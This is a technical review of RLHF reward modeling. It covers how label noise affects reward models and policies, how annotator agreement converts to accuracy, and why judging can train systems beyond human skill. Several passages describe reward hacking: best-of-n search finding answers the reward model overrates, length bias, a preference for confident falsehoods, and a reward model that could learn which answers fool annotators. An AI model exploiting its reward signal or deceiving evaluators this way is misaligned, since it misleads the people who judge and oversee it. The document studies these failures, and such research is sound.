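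*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern on RewardBench, a public test of how often reward models pick the better answer. Average accuracy was 84.3% with no added noise, 75.7% when random labels replaced half of the training labels, and 53.2% when all the labels were random. With two possible labels, replacing half of them at random would be equivalent to a flip rate of 25%. Accuracy held up best on safety questions, perhaps because the better answer is more obvious there.

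### Policies can lose more

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to what happens when a policy is optimized for high scores. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated 13 annotators by giving OpenAI's language models different prompts. They flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels and trained a reward model on each version. They then used each reward model for best-of-n, drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The simulated annotators, now without flips, compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

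With no labels flipped, the win rate kept rising as n grew. With 25% or 35% of labels flipped, it rose and then fell, as the search found answers that the reward model overrated. 25% was the lowest rate at which this happened, but the researchers tested only one lower rate above zero.

They also trained policies with PPO and asked people to compare the results with text-davinci-003:

| Labels used for training | Win rate judged by people |
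|---|---|
| Human annotators | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt, no flips | 50% |
| None (the supervised model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% flipped | 43% |

The noisy labels gave no improvement. Flipped labels may not be the only reason, because the simulated annotators included weaker models than GPT-4. The top row shows that more consistent labels don't always produce a better policy. A single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. The human labels still produced the better policy, probably because people also judged the results.

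Gao and colleagues measured the effect of label noise in smaller steps. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and used a 770-million-parameter policy to generate pairs of summaries and pairs of chat replies. They labelled the pairs with noise rates from 5% to 50%, then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the labels without a separate reward model. They measured how often the 11-billion-parameter model scored the trained policy's output above the supervised model's.

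Below a noise rate of 30%, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained policy still won more than half the comparisons at 45% noise, but at 50% noise, training made it worse. This pattern fits the rough rule, under which going from no noise to 10% is like losing about a third of the labels, while going from 30% to 40% is like losing three quarters of what was left at 30%.

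The narrower reward gaps that Wu measured also affect the policy. If flipped labels halve every gap, the best policy under PPO is the one that clean rewards would have given with twice the penalty for straying from the supervised model. The policy improves less because it stays closer to the supervised model. Developers can offset this by lowering the penalty, but that can't correct a wrong ranking. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so narrower gaps alone don't affect it.

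Wu also tested best-of-n, with 64 candidate answers to each of 200 requests, and measured gains on the scale of the reward model trained on unswapped labels. Choosing answers with a clean reward model gained 0.335 points, while choosing with one trained on 50% swapped labels, which are pure noise, gained nothing. Yet every reward model, including the one trained on noise, gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what seemed to be steady progress. The model trained on noise also tended to score longer answers higher, rather than scoring at random.

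### Where the mistakes fall

Gao and colleagues compared label flips spread evenly over all pairs with two kinds of noise concentrated on close pairs. At the same overall rate, all three did about the same harm. Wu, by contrast, found that flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while flipping those on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

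The results differ partly because the noise worked differently. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a close pair had at worst about an even chance of a wrong label, so the labels on such pairs were uninformative but not misleading. Wu reversed the label on every one of his close pairs. This difference doesn't explain why reversing the clearest pairs did so little damage. Wu suggests that close calls supply most of the learning signal, but under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reversed label on a clear pair should also have a large effect on the scores.

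Human mistakes probably fall between these cases. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous requests produce more disagreement.

### Cleaning labels or collecting more

Filtering removes good labels along with bad ones. By the rough rule, a filter that discards half the data must lower a 25% flip rate to below 15% to do as well as no filtering.

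Gao and colleagues' filter did better than that in some cases. They kept only pairs on which the reward model that defined the right answers was at least 80% confident, which removed more than half the data. This improved the policy when the wrong labels were mainly on close pairs, but not when they were spread evenly, because clear pairs were then as likely as close ones to be mislabeled. A threshold of 99% removed so much data that the policy got worse. Developers couldn't apply this filter in practice, because they don't have a reward model that defines the right answers.

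Developers have annotators' ratings of their own confidence. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering out low-confidence labels generally made their reward models less accurate. According to Liu and colleagues, however, Meta trained Llama 3 on only the top two of four grades, which ran from "significantly better" down to "marginally better". *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) supports Stiennon and colleagues' approach, finding that reward models for summarisation were more accurate when the training data covered a range of agreement among annotators.

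Low confidence in a label often means that the two answers are nearly equal, and such labels are still useful. When labels on close pairs conflict, they correctly keep the gap in scores small. Without close pairs, the reward model also has few examples of fine distinctions to learn from, and it will need to make such distinctions because a policy's answers to the same request are often alike.

When one response is obviously better, a label favoring the other is more likely to be a mistake. To find such labels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained several reward models on the same data and averaged their score differences for each pair of responses. Training on labels that the average strongly contradicted did harm. Filtering out these labels can help where filtering by confidence hurts, because it targets labels that contradict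 the scores, not just uncertain ones. But the reward models are trained on the same annotators' labels, so this filter has the same weakness as Dawid and Skene's method when most annotators share a mistake.

Detecting flipped labels is also far from perfect. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports a method that scores each label during training by how likely it is to be flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, a randomly chosen flipped label scored higher than a randomly chosen good one 73% of the time. If the scores for flipped and good labels follow bell curves of equal width, the 20 highest-scoring labels in every 100 would include about 8 or 9 flipped ones and 11 or 12 good ones.

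| What the developer does with those 20 labels | Flip rate afterwards | Information, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 14% | 13% more |
| Reverses them | 23% | 19% less |

Deleting the labels suspected of being wrong helps a little, about as much as buying 13% more labels. Reversing them does harm, because most of them were right. Giving doubtful labels less weight avoids having to choose between keeping them at full weight and deleting or reversing them.

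Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch many slips either. Wu had 50 online workers choose between chatbot answers and then justify their choices, but four times per worker he showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They noticed in 18 of 200 cases. In 42 others, they praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. Workers saw only one answer while giving their reasons, whereas ordinary annotation sites often leave both on the screen, so annotators may usually miss fewer slips than they did here.

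### Ten thousand labels: more pairs or more votes?

A developer with money for 10,000 labels could collect one label on each of 10,000 pairs, or five on each of 2,000 and keep the majority. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, the second plan gives labels that are 84% accurate, but only a fifth as many. The rough rule converts both plans into an equivalent number of perfect labels, by multiplying the number of pairs by $(2a-1)^2$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the label that goes into training:

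| Each annotator's accuracy | 10,000 pairs, one label each | 2,000 pairs, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 69 |
| 70% | 1,600 | 908 |
| 90% | 6,400 | 1,932 |

Labeling 10,000 pairs once each works better than labeling 2,000 pairs five times each at every level of annotator accuracy. The advantage is largest when annotators are good, because the extra votes then mostly repeat the first. Majority voting also loses information by treating a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Training on the share of votes would recover most of that loss, but 2,000 pairs would still give the reward model fewer kinds of difference to learn from than 10,000.

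Taking the majority of five votes on each pair can be better value than labelling more pairs once each if the pairs themselves cost money. For annotators who are right 70% of the time, this happens once producing a new pair costs more than about 1.2 times as much as a label, which could be the case when experts write the requests or the pairs are generated video. Repeated votes also help if the reward model is likely to memorise its labels, or if the developer wants to find out which annotators are unreliable and which pairs people disagree on. They matter most in a test set, because every wrong label there distorts the measurement, and training on more pairs won't fix it.

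### Grades and ties

To test finer labels, Liu and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter reward model supply the probability that one answer was better than the other. They turned that probability into labels with two, three or five grades and trained two smaller reward models on each version. Accuracy on RewardBench, whose pairs come from outside the training data, was:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
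|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a middle grade for ties. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the choice of labels changed accuracy by about half a point or less.

The simulated grades were correct on average by design, but human grades may not be. One annotator may choose "slightly better" where another would choose "better". Liu and colleagues suggest defining the words numerically in the instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Annotators would then have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

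A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied how many were ties. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed until all of the pairs were ties, when the models had nothing to rank and did no better than chance. But ties did stop the models from becoming overconfident. Gemma's average loss, measured against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities, was 6.5 with no ties and 0.6 when a quarter of the pairs were ties.

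For some tasks, comparisons may not be the best way to collect labels. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge generated videos, either in pairs or one at a time as a pass or a fail on a specific fault such as a deformed body. The annotators agreed on 77% of the pass-or-fail judgements and 55% of the comparisons. The gap was smaller on a measure that allows for chance agreement (0.49 against 0.35). To train a reward model, the researchers paired videos that passed with videos that failed, even when the two came from different requests, and treated two passes as a tie. They left out pairs of fails because one deformed body can be much worse than another.

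## Do reward models judge better than individual annotators?

Most comparisons have no known correct answer, so researchers score a reward model by how often it picks the output that an annotator picked. Suppose it does so for 76% of labels, while two annotators pick the same output for 73% of pairs. Some of the reward model's mismatches are the annotators' mistakes, so it is not necessarily wrong on 24% of pairs or only slightly better than a person. With a few assumptions, researchers can work out how many of the mismatches are the annotators' mistakes.

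### From agreement to accuracy

Assume that one output in each pair is better, that every annotator picks it with probability $p$, and that their mistakes are independent. In this standard model of noisy annotators, as *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) notes, two annotators disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is:

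$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

An agreement rate of 73% gives an accuracy of about 84%. An accuracy of 16% would produce the same agreement, so the formula also assumes that annotators do better than chance.

A reward model with accuracy $q$ matches a label when it and the annotator are both right or both wrong. Its match rate $m$ is therefore:

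$$m = qp + (1-q)(1-p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{m+p-1}{2p-1}$$

With annotators who are 84% accurate, a match rate of 76% means that the reward model is about 88% accurate. Even a perfect judge would match only 84% of these labels, because the other 16% are wrong. The same score can therefore mean very different things, depending on how noisy the labels are:

| Two annotators agree | Each annotator's accuracy, and the highest possible match rate | Accuracy of a reward model that matches 70% of labels |
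|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 95% |
| 65% | 77% | 87% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% |
| 75% | 85% | 78% |
| 80% | 89% | 76% |

The middle row shows that, under these assumptions, a reward model is more accurate than the annotators if it agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. Their agreement rate does not limit its score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 67% on F1 and people scored 57%. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

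### Where the formulas can mislead

Some pairs are harder than others, so annotators' mistakes cluster on the same pairs. If annotators were always right on 46% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest, they would still agree 73% of the time but be only 73% accurate. More generally, if annotators do no worse than chance on any pair and their mistakes are otherwise independent, 73% agreement implies an average accuracy between 73% and 84%.

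Uneven difficulty can also break the simple test. In this invented example, a reward model is better than annotators on easy pairs and worse on hard ones:

| | Annotators' accuracy | Reward model's accuracy | Annotators agree | Reward model matches labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Hard half | 70% | 55% | 58% | 52% |
| All pairs | 80% | 77.5% | 70% | 71% |

The reward model agrees with annotators slightly more often than they agree with each other, but it is less accurate than they are. Labels on hard pairs are so noisy that the model's mistakes on those pairs barely lower its agreement rate.

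The formulas count a shared mistake as a correct answer. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, a fluent but false sentence makes the worse output look better, and the reward model learns the annotators' preference for it. The agreement and match rates stay at 73% and 76%, but the annotators' true accuracy is 77%, not the 84% the formulas give, and the reward model's is 81%, not 88%. The formulas also count real disagreement as error, because they assume every pair has a right answer.

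$p$ is the annotators' average accuracy. In a large pool where half the annotators are 95% accurate and half are 73% accurate, two annotators would also agree about 73% of the time. A reward model with 88% accuracy would be more accurate than the pool's average but less accurate than half its annotators.

The summarisation study allows a rough check of the independence assumption. On summaries from the smaller supervised model, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time and researchers 73%. If errors were independent, an annotator and a researcher would have agreed about 71% of the time, but they agreed 78% of the time. The 73% figure has a standard error of 4 points, and the three rates may come from different sets of pairs, so this doesn't refute the assumption. But it suggests that accuracies inferred from the assumption are rough, and that direct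 comparisons between agreement rates deserve more weight.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, use weaker assumptions and set limits on accuracy rather than estimating it. They show that the average annotator's accuracy is at most about the square root of the average rate at which annotators agree, as long as one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. A model's accuracy is at least the rate at which it matches the annotators' pooled labels, as long as, when a pooled label is wrong, the model is right more often than it repeats the mistake. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

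Some classifiers pass this test. In one dataset, five annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 10,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Xu and colleagues calculated that the average annotator could be at most 90.4% accurate. The best model matched 91.9% of the pooled labels, and they were more than 99.9% confident that it was better than the average annotator. On a task with five grades of sentiment, however, the test was inconclusive, because the best model matched only 59% of the pooled labels and the annotators' upper limit was at least 66%.

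The evidence also doesn't show whether the summarisation reward model judges better than the average annotator. With 69% agreement, the average annotator could be up to 83% accurate, and the reward model matched the majority of a panel on 72.5% of pairs. The second assumption is also doubtful for any reward model, because the model may have learned its annotators' mistakes from their labels.

### Reward models and their own annotators

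Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on summaries from several sources. The table shows the results for their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model:

| Source of both summaries | Two annotators agree | Reward model agrees with an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| Larger supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy trained with RLHF | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| Supervised model for news articles | 66.9% | 66.5% |

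The reward model is ahead in two rows and behind in two, and every gap is smaller than its standard error. By this measure, it judges about as well as one of its annotators. The result for news articles is perhaps the most impressive, since the model's training comparisons were all about Reddit posts.

Agreement is lowest on summaries from the trained policy, although the annotators' figure there is uncertain by about 6 points. A policy that has learned to avoid obvious faults writes summaries that are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar effect in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where reward models were less accurate on pairs where both answers scored high. They suggest this is because good answers take more skill to distinguish, are rare in the training data, and have scores that are closer together.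 A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore probably overstates its accuracy late in training, when the policy's answers are best.

OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow written instructions, also predicted annotators' choices about as well as other annotators did. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models matched 72.4% of choices by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the group left out. The difference suggests that some of what a reward model learns is specific to the annotators whose choices it was trained on.

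OpenAI also hired annotators who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened annotators did. They may have shared habits or judged easier pairs of responses, so the higher agreement doesn't show that they were more skilled.

### Panels, experts and the best annotators

The researchers in the summarisation study set the standard for a good summary, so agreement with them is closer to judge accuracy than agreement between annotators. On summaries from the smaller supervised model, the rates were:

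| Judge | Agreement with a researcher |
|---|---|
| Another researcher | 73% |
| One annotator | 78% |
| Majority of three or more annotators | 84% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 72% |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 78% |

The larger reward model, trained on tens of thousands of labels, again ties with a single annotator, and the panel is 6 points ahead of both. The standard errors are 2 to 5 points, so the panel's lead over the reward model could be due to chance, but the jury theorem predicts such a lead. Elsewhere in the study, taking the majority of three labels raised the annotators' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

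The reward model also agreed with researchers at least as often as they agreed with each other. But the researchers' quick judgements were noisy, so matching them may not put the model at expert level. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may come from persuasion, but if most of it comes from noticing what one of them had missed, the reward model judges much less well than an expert who takes time over the decision.

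The study doesn't directly compare the reward model with the best annotator. Agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The 85% figure reflects both the annotators' skill and the ease of the pairs, so we can't tell from it how far ahead the best annotators were. Stiennon and colleagues claim only that the larger reward model "begins approaching the accuracy of a single human".

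### Clear preferences and close calls

Meta tested its two Llama 2 reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on labels it had kept out of training. Each model's match rate depended heavily on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
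| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

On the closest pairs, the reward models were barely more accurate than chance. They may be unable to tell such answers apart, or the labels may be close to random, in which case no judge could score much higher. Whether an overall score of 63% is good depends on how often annotators agree with each other on these pairs. It is poor if they agree on 75% of them, but good if they agree on 60%. Meta compared its reward models with other models, including GPT-4, which matched 59% of the helpfulness labels. The comparison shows that the reward models predicted Meta's annotators well for their time, but not that they judged better than those annotators.

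Asking the same person twice shows more clearly how noisy close calls are, because it excludes differences in taste. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases, with 73.9% consistency where they had first called it much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If slips on the two days were independent, a model that knew each person's settled preferences perfectly would match about 85% of their strong choices and 71% of their slight ones. The sample is small and the task differs from Meta's, but much of the fall in Meta's table could come from noise in the labels.

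### Leave-one-out tests

A fairer way to compare a person with a model is to set one annotator's labels aside and measure how often that annotator and the model each match the majority choice of the other annotators. Both are then scored against the same target, which is less noisy than a single label. The details of this comparison matter a lot, as two recent datasets show.

*TASTE* (2026) reports five designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs. It calculates that a single designer matches the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, and treats a model that scores higher as more decisive than the average designer on cases where that designer would waver. But the calculation includes the designer's own vote in the majority. When the designers split 3–2, as they did on 47% of pairs, 60% of them count as correct. If each designer had to predict the majority of the other four, the three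 in the majority would face a 2–2 tie and the two in the minority would be outvoted. With a tie counted as half right, the designers would score 30% on those pairs, and the average designer's overall score would fall to about 60%. A model that matched the panel's majority on 70% of pairs would therefore probably be better than a typical designer, even though it scored below 74.1%.

In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators labelled 156 scenarios according to whether an AI agent should act or check with its user first. Each annotator's score covers only the scenarios on which the other two agreed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority 73.4% of the time, just below the range for people, but its score appears to cover every scenario with a majority, including the 70 on which the annotators split two to one. They were unanimous on another 79, which gives the average annotator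 a score of about 77%. On the same mix of scenarios as the annotators, the model would score about 79%.

The team that built the 13 simulated annotators described earlier measured how often people and models agreed with the majority vote of three people. A person outside the three agreed with it 66% of the time, the pool of simulated annotators 65%, and the best GPT-4 prompt 68%. The models were therefore about as good as one person at predicting what a small group would choose, though none of them was a reward model trained on those people's labels.

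An overall result can also hide large differences on individual pairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that switching between two pools of annotators reversed 29.8% of the labels but left the order of models on the leaderboard unchanged. Each pool had only two people per item, and the two experts disagreed on half the items when ties were allowed. A reward model could likewise rank whole systems correctly while misjudging many pairs. Policy optimisation depends on its scores for individual answers, so correct rankings of systems are weak evidence that those scores are good enough for training.

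### Tests with an agreed answer

The best evidence that a reward model can judge better than people comes from Anthropic. Its researchers wrote a set of comparisons to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and decided in advance which answer in each was better. Their reward model later picked that answer 86% of the time. Another research group had reported a mean human score of 75% on the same set.

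The model's 11-point lead over the average person is large, but it doesn't show whether the model would beat the best person or a panel. The people who scored 75% were not the annotators whose labels trained the model. Anthropic had told the training annotators that lying isn't helpful, so the model may have learned a standard that the other group didn't know about. The model's 86% score measures agreement with Anthropic's view of a good answer, which depends partly on values.

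In each of its three most confident mistakes, the model scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer that contained misleading information above one that admitted ignorance. Anthropic's researchers did not expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and say that annotators often preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

Stiennon and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which annotators improved summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84.1% of the time. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The reward model was more biased towards longer summaries than the people it was meant to imitate. Its overall score doesn't show this because the same bias helped it choose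 correctly when edits made summaries longer.

### Pooling or pretraining?

When a reward model matches or beats its annotators, one possible reason is that it pools their labels. Another is that it starts from a language model trained on far more text than any annotator has read.

Anthropic's results give some direct evidence that pooling works. Annotators chose between two answers at each turn of their own conversations, so a pair usually had one label and no record of how other people would have voted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels still predicted the split accurately. Where the gap in its scores implied that 73% of annotators would prefer an answer, about 73% of the test labels favoured that answer. A single annotator's label can't supply that probability. But accurate probabilities don't guarantee good judgement, because a model that gave each answer a 50% chance would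 also be right on average.

The summarisation study lets us roughly separate what a reward model learns from human comparisons from what the model had already learned. A supervised model that hasn't been trained on comparisons can serve as a crude judge by picking the summary to which it assigns a higher probability. Used this way, the larger supervised model agreed with researchers 63% of the time. A reward model of the same size, trained on the comparisons, agreed with them 78% of the time, so the labels seem to have added about 15 points. Some of that gain may be knowledge that the supervised model already had but that its probabilities didn't reflect.

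Pretraining also mattered. The smaller reward model, trained on the same comparisons, agreed with researchers only 72% of the time. In their experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. Going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters would therefore raise accuracy about as much as collecting 15 times as many labels.

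Anthropic's reward model had also trained on other preference data before the annotators' labels, so its lead over people on the test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can't be credited to pooling alone. GPT-4's result in the leave-one-out test also suggests that a model can match a person without pooling that group's labels, since GPT-4 did as well as a person without training on them. It may have learned from other people's preferences during training.

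Reward models still differ widely in 2026. *DualEval* (2026) tested a proprietary reward model and a public one on 891 pairs for which human voters had picked a clear winner. The proprietary model matched about 75% of the votes and the public one about 62%. The gap was largest in mathematics (87.5% against 70.8%) and coding (73.9% against 57.3%), where knowledge of the subject should help most. The training labels may also differ, so the underlying models may not explain the whole gap. Researchers would need a second vote on each pair to show that either reward model judges better than a voter.

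How much annotators must teach a reward model depends on where its skill comes from. If it can already tell true statements from false ones, the labels only have to teach it that people prefer true ones, and annotators can do that with examples they can check. The reward model could then judge facts that none of the annotators knows. But if annotators often favour confident falsehoods, the same ability could help it identify the answers most likely to fool them.

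## Why people can train a system to do what they cannot do themselves

A reward model that judges no better than one annotator could still train a policy that writes better than that annotator, as long as judging takes less skill than writing. For some tasks it clearly does. Few people can find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 and 97 do. Whether judging also takes less skill for summaries and chat answers is harder to establish and varies a lot between tasks.

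### A backflip nobody could demonstrate

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To demonstrate the flip, a person would have to choose the force at each joint from moment to moment, in a body unlike their own. The researchers instead watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. They trained the robot on these choices with RLHF and kept comparing clips as the policy improved. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip again.

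A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so all 900 labels together hold no more than about 113 typed characters. That is far too little to describe how every joint should move, but annotators only had to indicate which attempts came closer to the goal. The policy learned the movements by practising for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post about the same work.

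The evidence for the backflip is a video, and the researchers judged the clips themselves. OpenAI reports that they also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and that the robot trained on it, without any labels, did a much less elegant backflip. So people could already roughly specify this task, even though they couldn't perform it.

Human judgement was sometimes more useful for training than a game's own score. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on the score learned slowly because it rarely passed another car by chance. Annotators tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels did better.

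The reward model also has to represent what the annotators see. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a harder version of the task, in which Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it couldn't count rotations. The paper's own reward model worked because it took account of what had happened earlier in the jump.

### Copying people copies their slips

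Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for writing more carefully than the people it learns from. Suppose one in five of the human summaries is careless. The training loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to what the person wrote. Looking only at whether each summary is careless, a model that writes careless summaries 20% of the time has a loss of:

$$-0.2\log 0.2 - 0.8\log 0.8 = 0.50$$

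If the model cut its share of careless summaries to 1%, the loss would rise to 0.93, because the model would give very little probability to a fifth of the data. Training would push the share back towards 20%.

This loss also gives no credit for a good summary that nobody wrote, because any probability the model puts on that summary is taken away from the ones in the data. A reward model can give it a high score if it has the qualities that annotators preferred in other summaries.

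Comparisons therefore allow a policy to write better summaries than annotators do, but they don't guarantee it. The reward model has to score a new kind of summary correctly, and the policy has to produce such summaries at least occasionally during training, because it is rewarded only for summaries it produces.

### Knowledge that people use but cannot state

Part of the difference between judging and writing may come from tacit knowledge. Cunningham compares it to memory, where people are much better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it. In his mathematical model, the quality of a text is a weighted sum of its features, each present (+1) or absent (−1). People react to a text using one set of weights, but when they explain their reactions or plan a text of their own, they can use only a second, less accurate set.

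An invented annotator of summaries might have these weights:

| Feature | Weight in the annotator's reactions | Weight the annotator would state |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the date | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions the writer's feelings | 1 | −1 |
| Opens with the background | −2 | 1 |

If the annotator follows the stated weights when writing a summary, the summary will give the date, leave out the feelings and open with the background. Its quality, measured by the annotator's own reactions, is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. The best of the eight possible summaries gives the date, mentions the feelings and doesn't open with the background, so its quality is 3 + 1 + 2 = 6.

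Labels reveal the weights behind an annotator's reactions. If two summaries differ only in whether they open with the background, their qualities differ by 4, and under the Bradley-Terry model the annotator picks the one that doesn't open with it 98% of the time, even though the same annotator would have advised a writer to put the background first. A reward model fitted to enough such labels learns the first column of weights, and a computer can then search for the summary that scores highest.

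Cunningham assumes, for simplicity, that the tacit weights are exactly right. Real annotators' reactions can be wrong too, and then the search finds whatever best exploits the mistake.

The model also makes human writers look more limited than they are. A writer can read a draft, notice that it feels wrong and try another, and so use tacit knowledge in writing. But 20 features give more than a million combinations, far more than anyone would try when drafting a two-sentence summary. The policy in the summarisation study generated about a million summaries in total during training, spread over many posts. Some of the apparent gap between judging and writing may just be a difference in how many attempts people and policies can make.

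### How often people preferred the model's summaries

Stiennon and colleagues report how often annotators preferred each policy's summaries to the Reddit writers' own:

| Policy | Preferred to the Reddit writer's summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised model, about ten times the size of the smaller RLHF policy | 43% |
| RLHF, 1.3 billion parameters | 61% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters | about 70% |
| RLHF, 6.7 billion parameters, adjusted for length | about 65% |

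The last row is included because annotators tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that the policies learned to write summaries as long as the rules allowed. Length accounts for about a third of the gap between supervised learning and RLHF at 6.7 billion parameters.

Annotators also rated each summary individually on a seven-point scale. They gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the larger RLHF policy's summaries, 23% of the Reddit writers' and 20% of the supervised model's. The RLHF policy beat the supervised model on coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the largest gain in coverage.

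Cunningham's objection, that the Reddit writers weren't following the annotators' instructions, also applies to the supervised model, which learned from those writers. The difference between 43% and 61% therefore partly reflects that the RLHF policy had learned what these annotators were looking for, and it may also reflect better writing. The large gain in coverage fits the first explanation, because the instructions prioritized capturing the essence of the post. The gain in coherence fits the second better, since most people who write a summary want it to make sense.

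Human reference summaries can also be very easy to beat. In a standard collection of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. By this measure, a program that copies three sentences is better than the human reference, even though it doesn't write better than people. A fairer test would be to pay annotators to write summaries to the same instructions, with time to revise, and have other annotators compare them with the policy's.

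### What imitation can do without a judge

RLHF would have a large advantage over copying if copying reproduced all of people's slips, but developers don't have to sample from an imitator in the proportions it has learned. They can lower the temperature $T$, a setting that raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and close to 0 the model almost always picks its most probable option.

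Suppose that in some chess position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the other 60% are split evenly between three different blunders. An imitator at various temperatures would choose as follows:

| Temperature | Best move | Each blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The imitator now plays this position better than a typical player in its training data, although nobody told it which move was best. In effect, it picks the players' most common move. If all the players who missed the best move had made the same blunder, lowering the temperature would have made the imitator blunder every time. The method therefore works only if players make different mistakes, at least in the positions that decide games.

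Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained models on records of online chess games between players rated no higher than a set ceiling, then sampled moves at very low temperature. Models trained with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. On the usual rating scale, a player rated 500 higher than an opponent can expect to win about 95% of the available points. However, a model trained with a ceiling of 1500 did not play above that rating, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity in its training data.

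Abreu and colleagues later extended the idea in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), using simulated experts who each knew different facts. They distinguished three mechanisms much like those in Cunningham's account of imitation: averaging out experts' errors, relying on the right expert for each question, and combining knowledge that no single expert has.

Touvron and colleagues' claim that the best annotators' writing ability caps a fine-tuned model is too strong as a general rule, as the chess result shows. But the result doesn't show that imitation can replace judging. If only 5% of players find a brilliant move and 60% play a decent one, sampling at a low temperature removes the brilliant move along with the blunders. A judge who can see that the brilliant move wins would make the model more likely to play it.

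Voting is also harder to apply to text. Two people rarely write the same summary, so there is usually no most common one to pick, and lowering the sampling temperature only affects the choice of one token at a time. Stiennon and colleagues note that favouring more probable text can improve quality but can also cause repetition and other faults.

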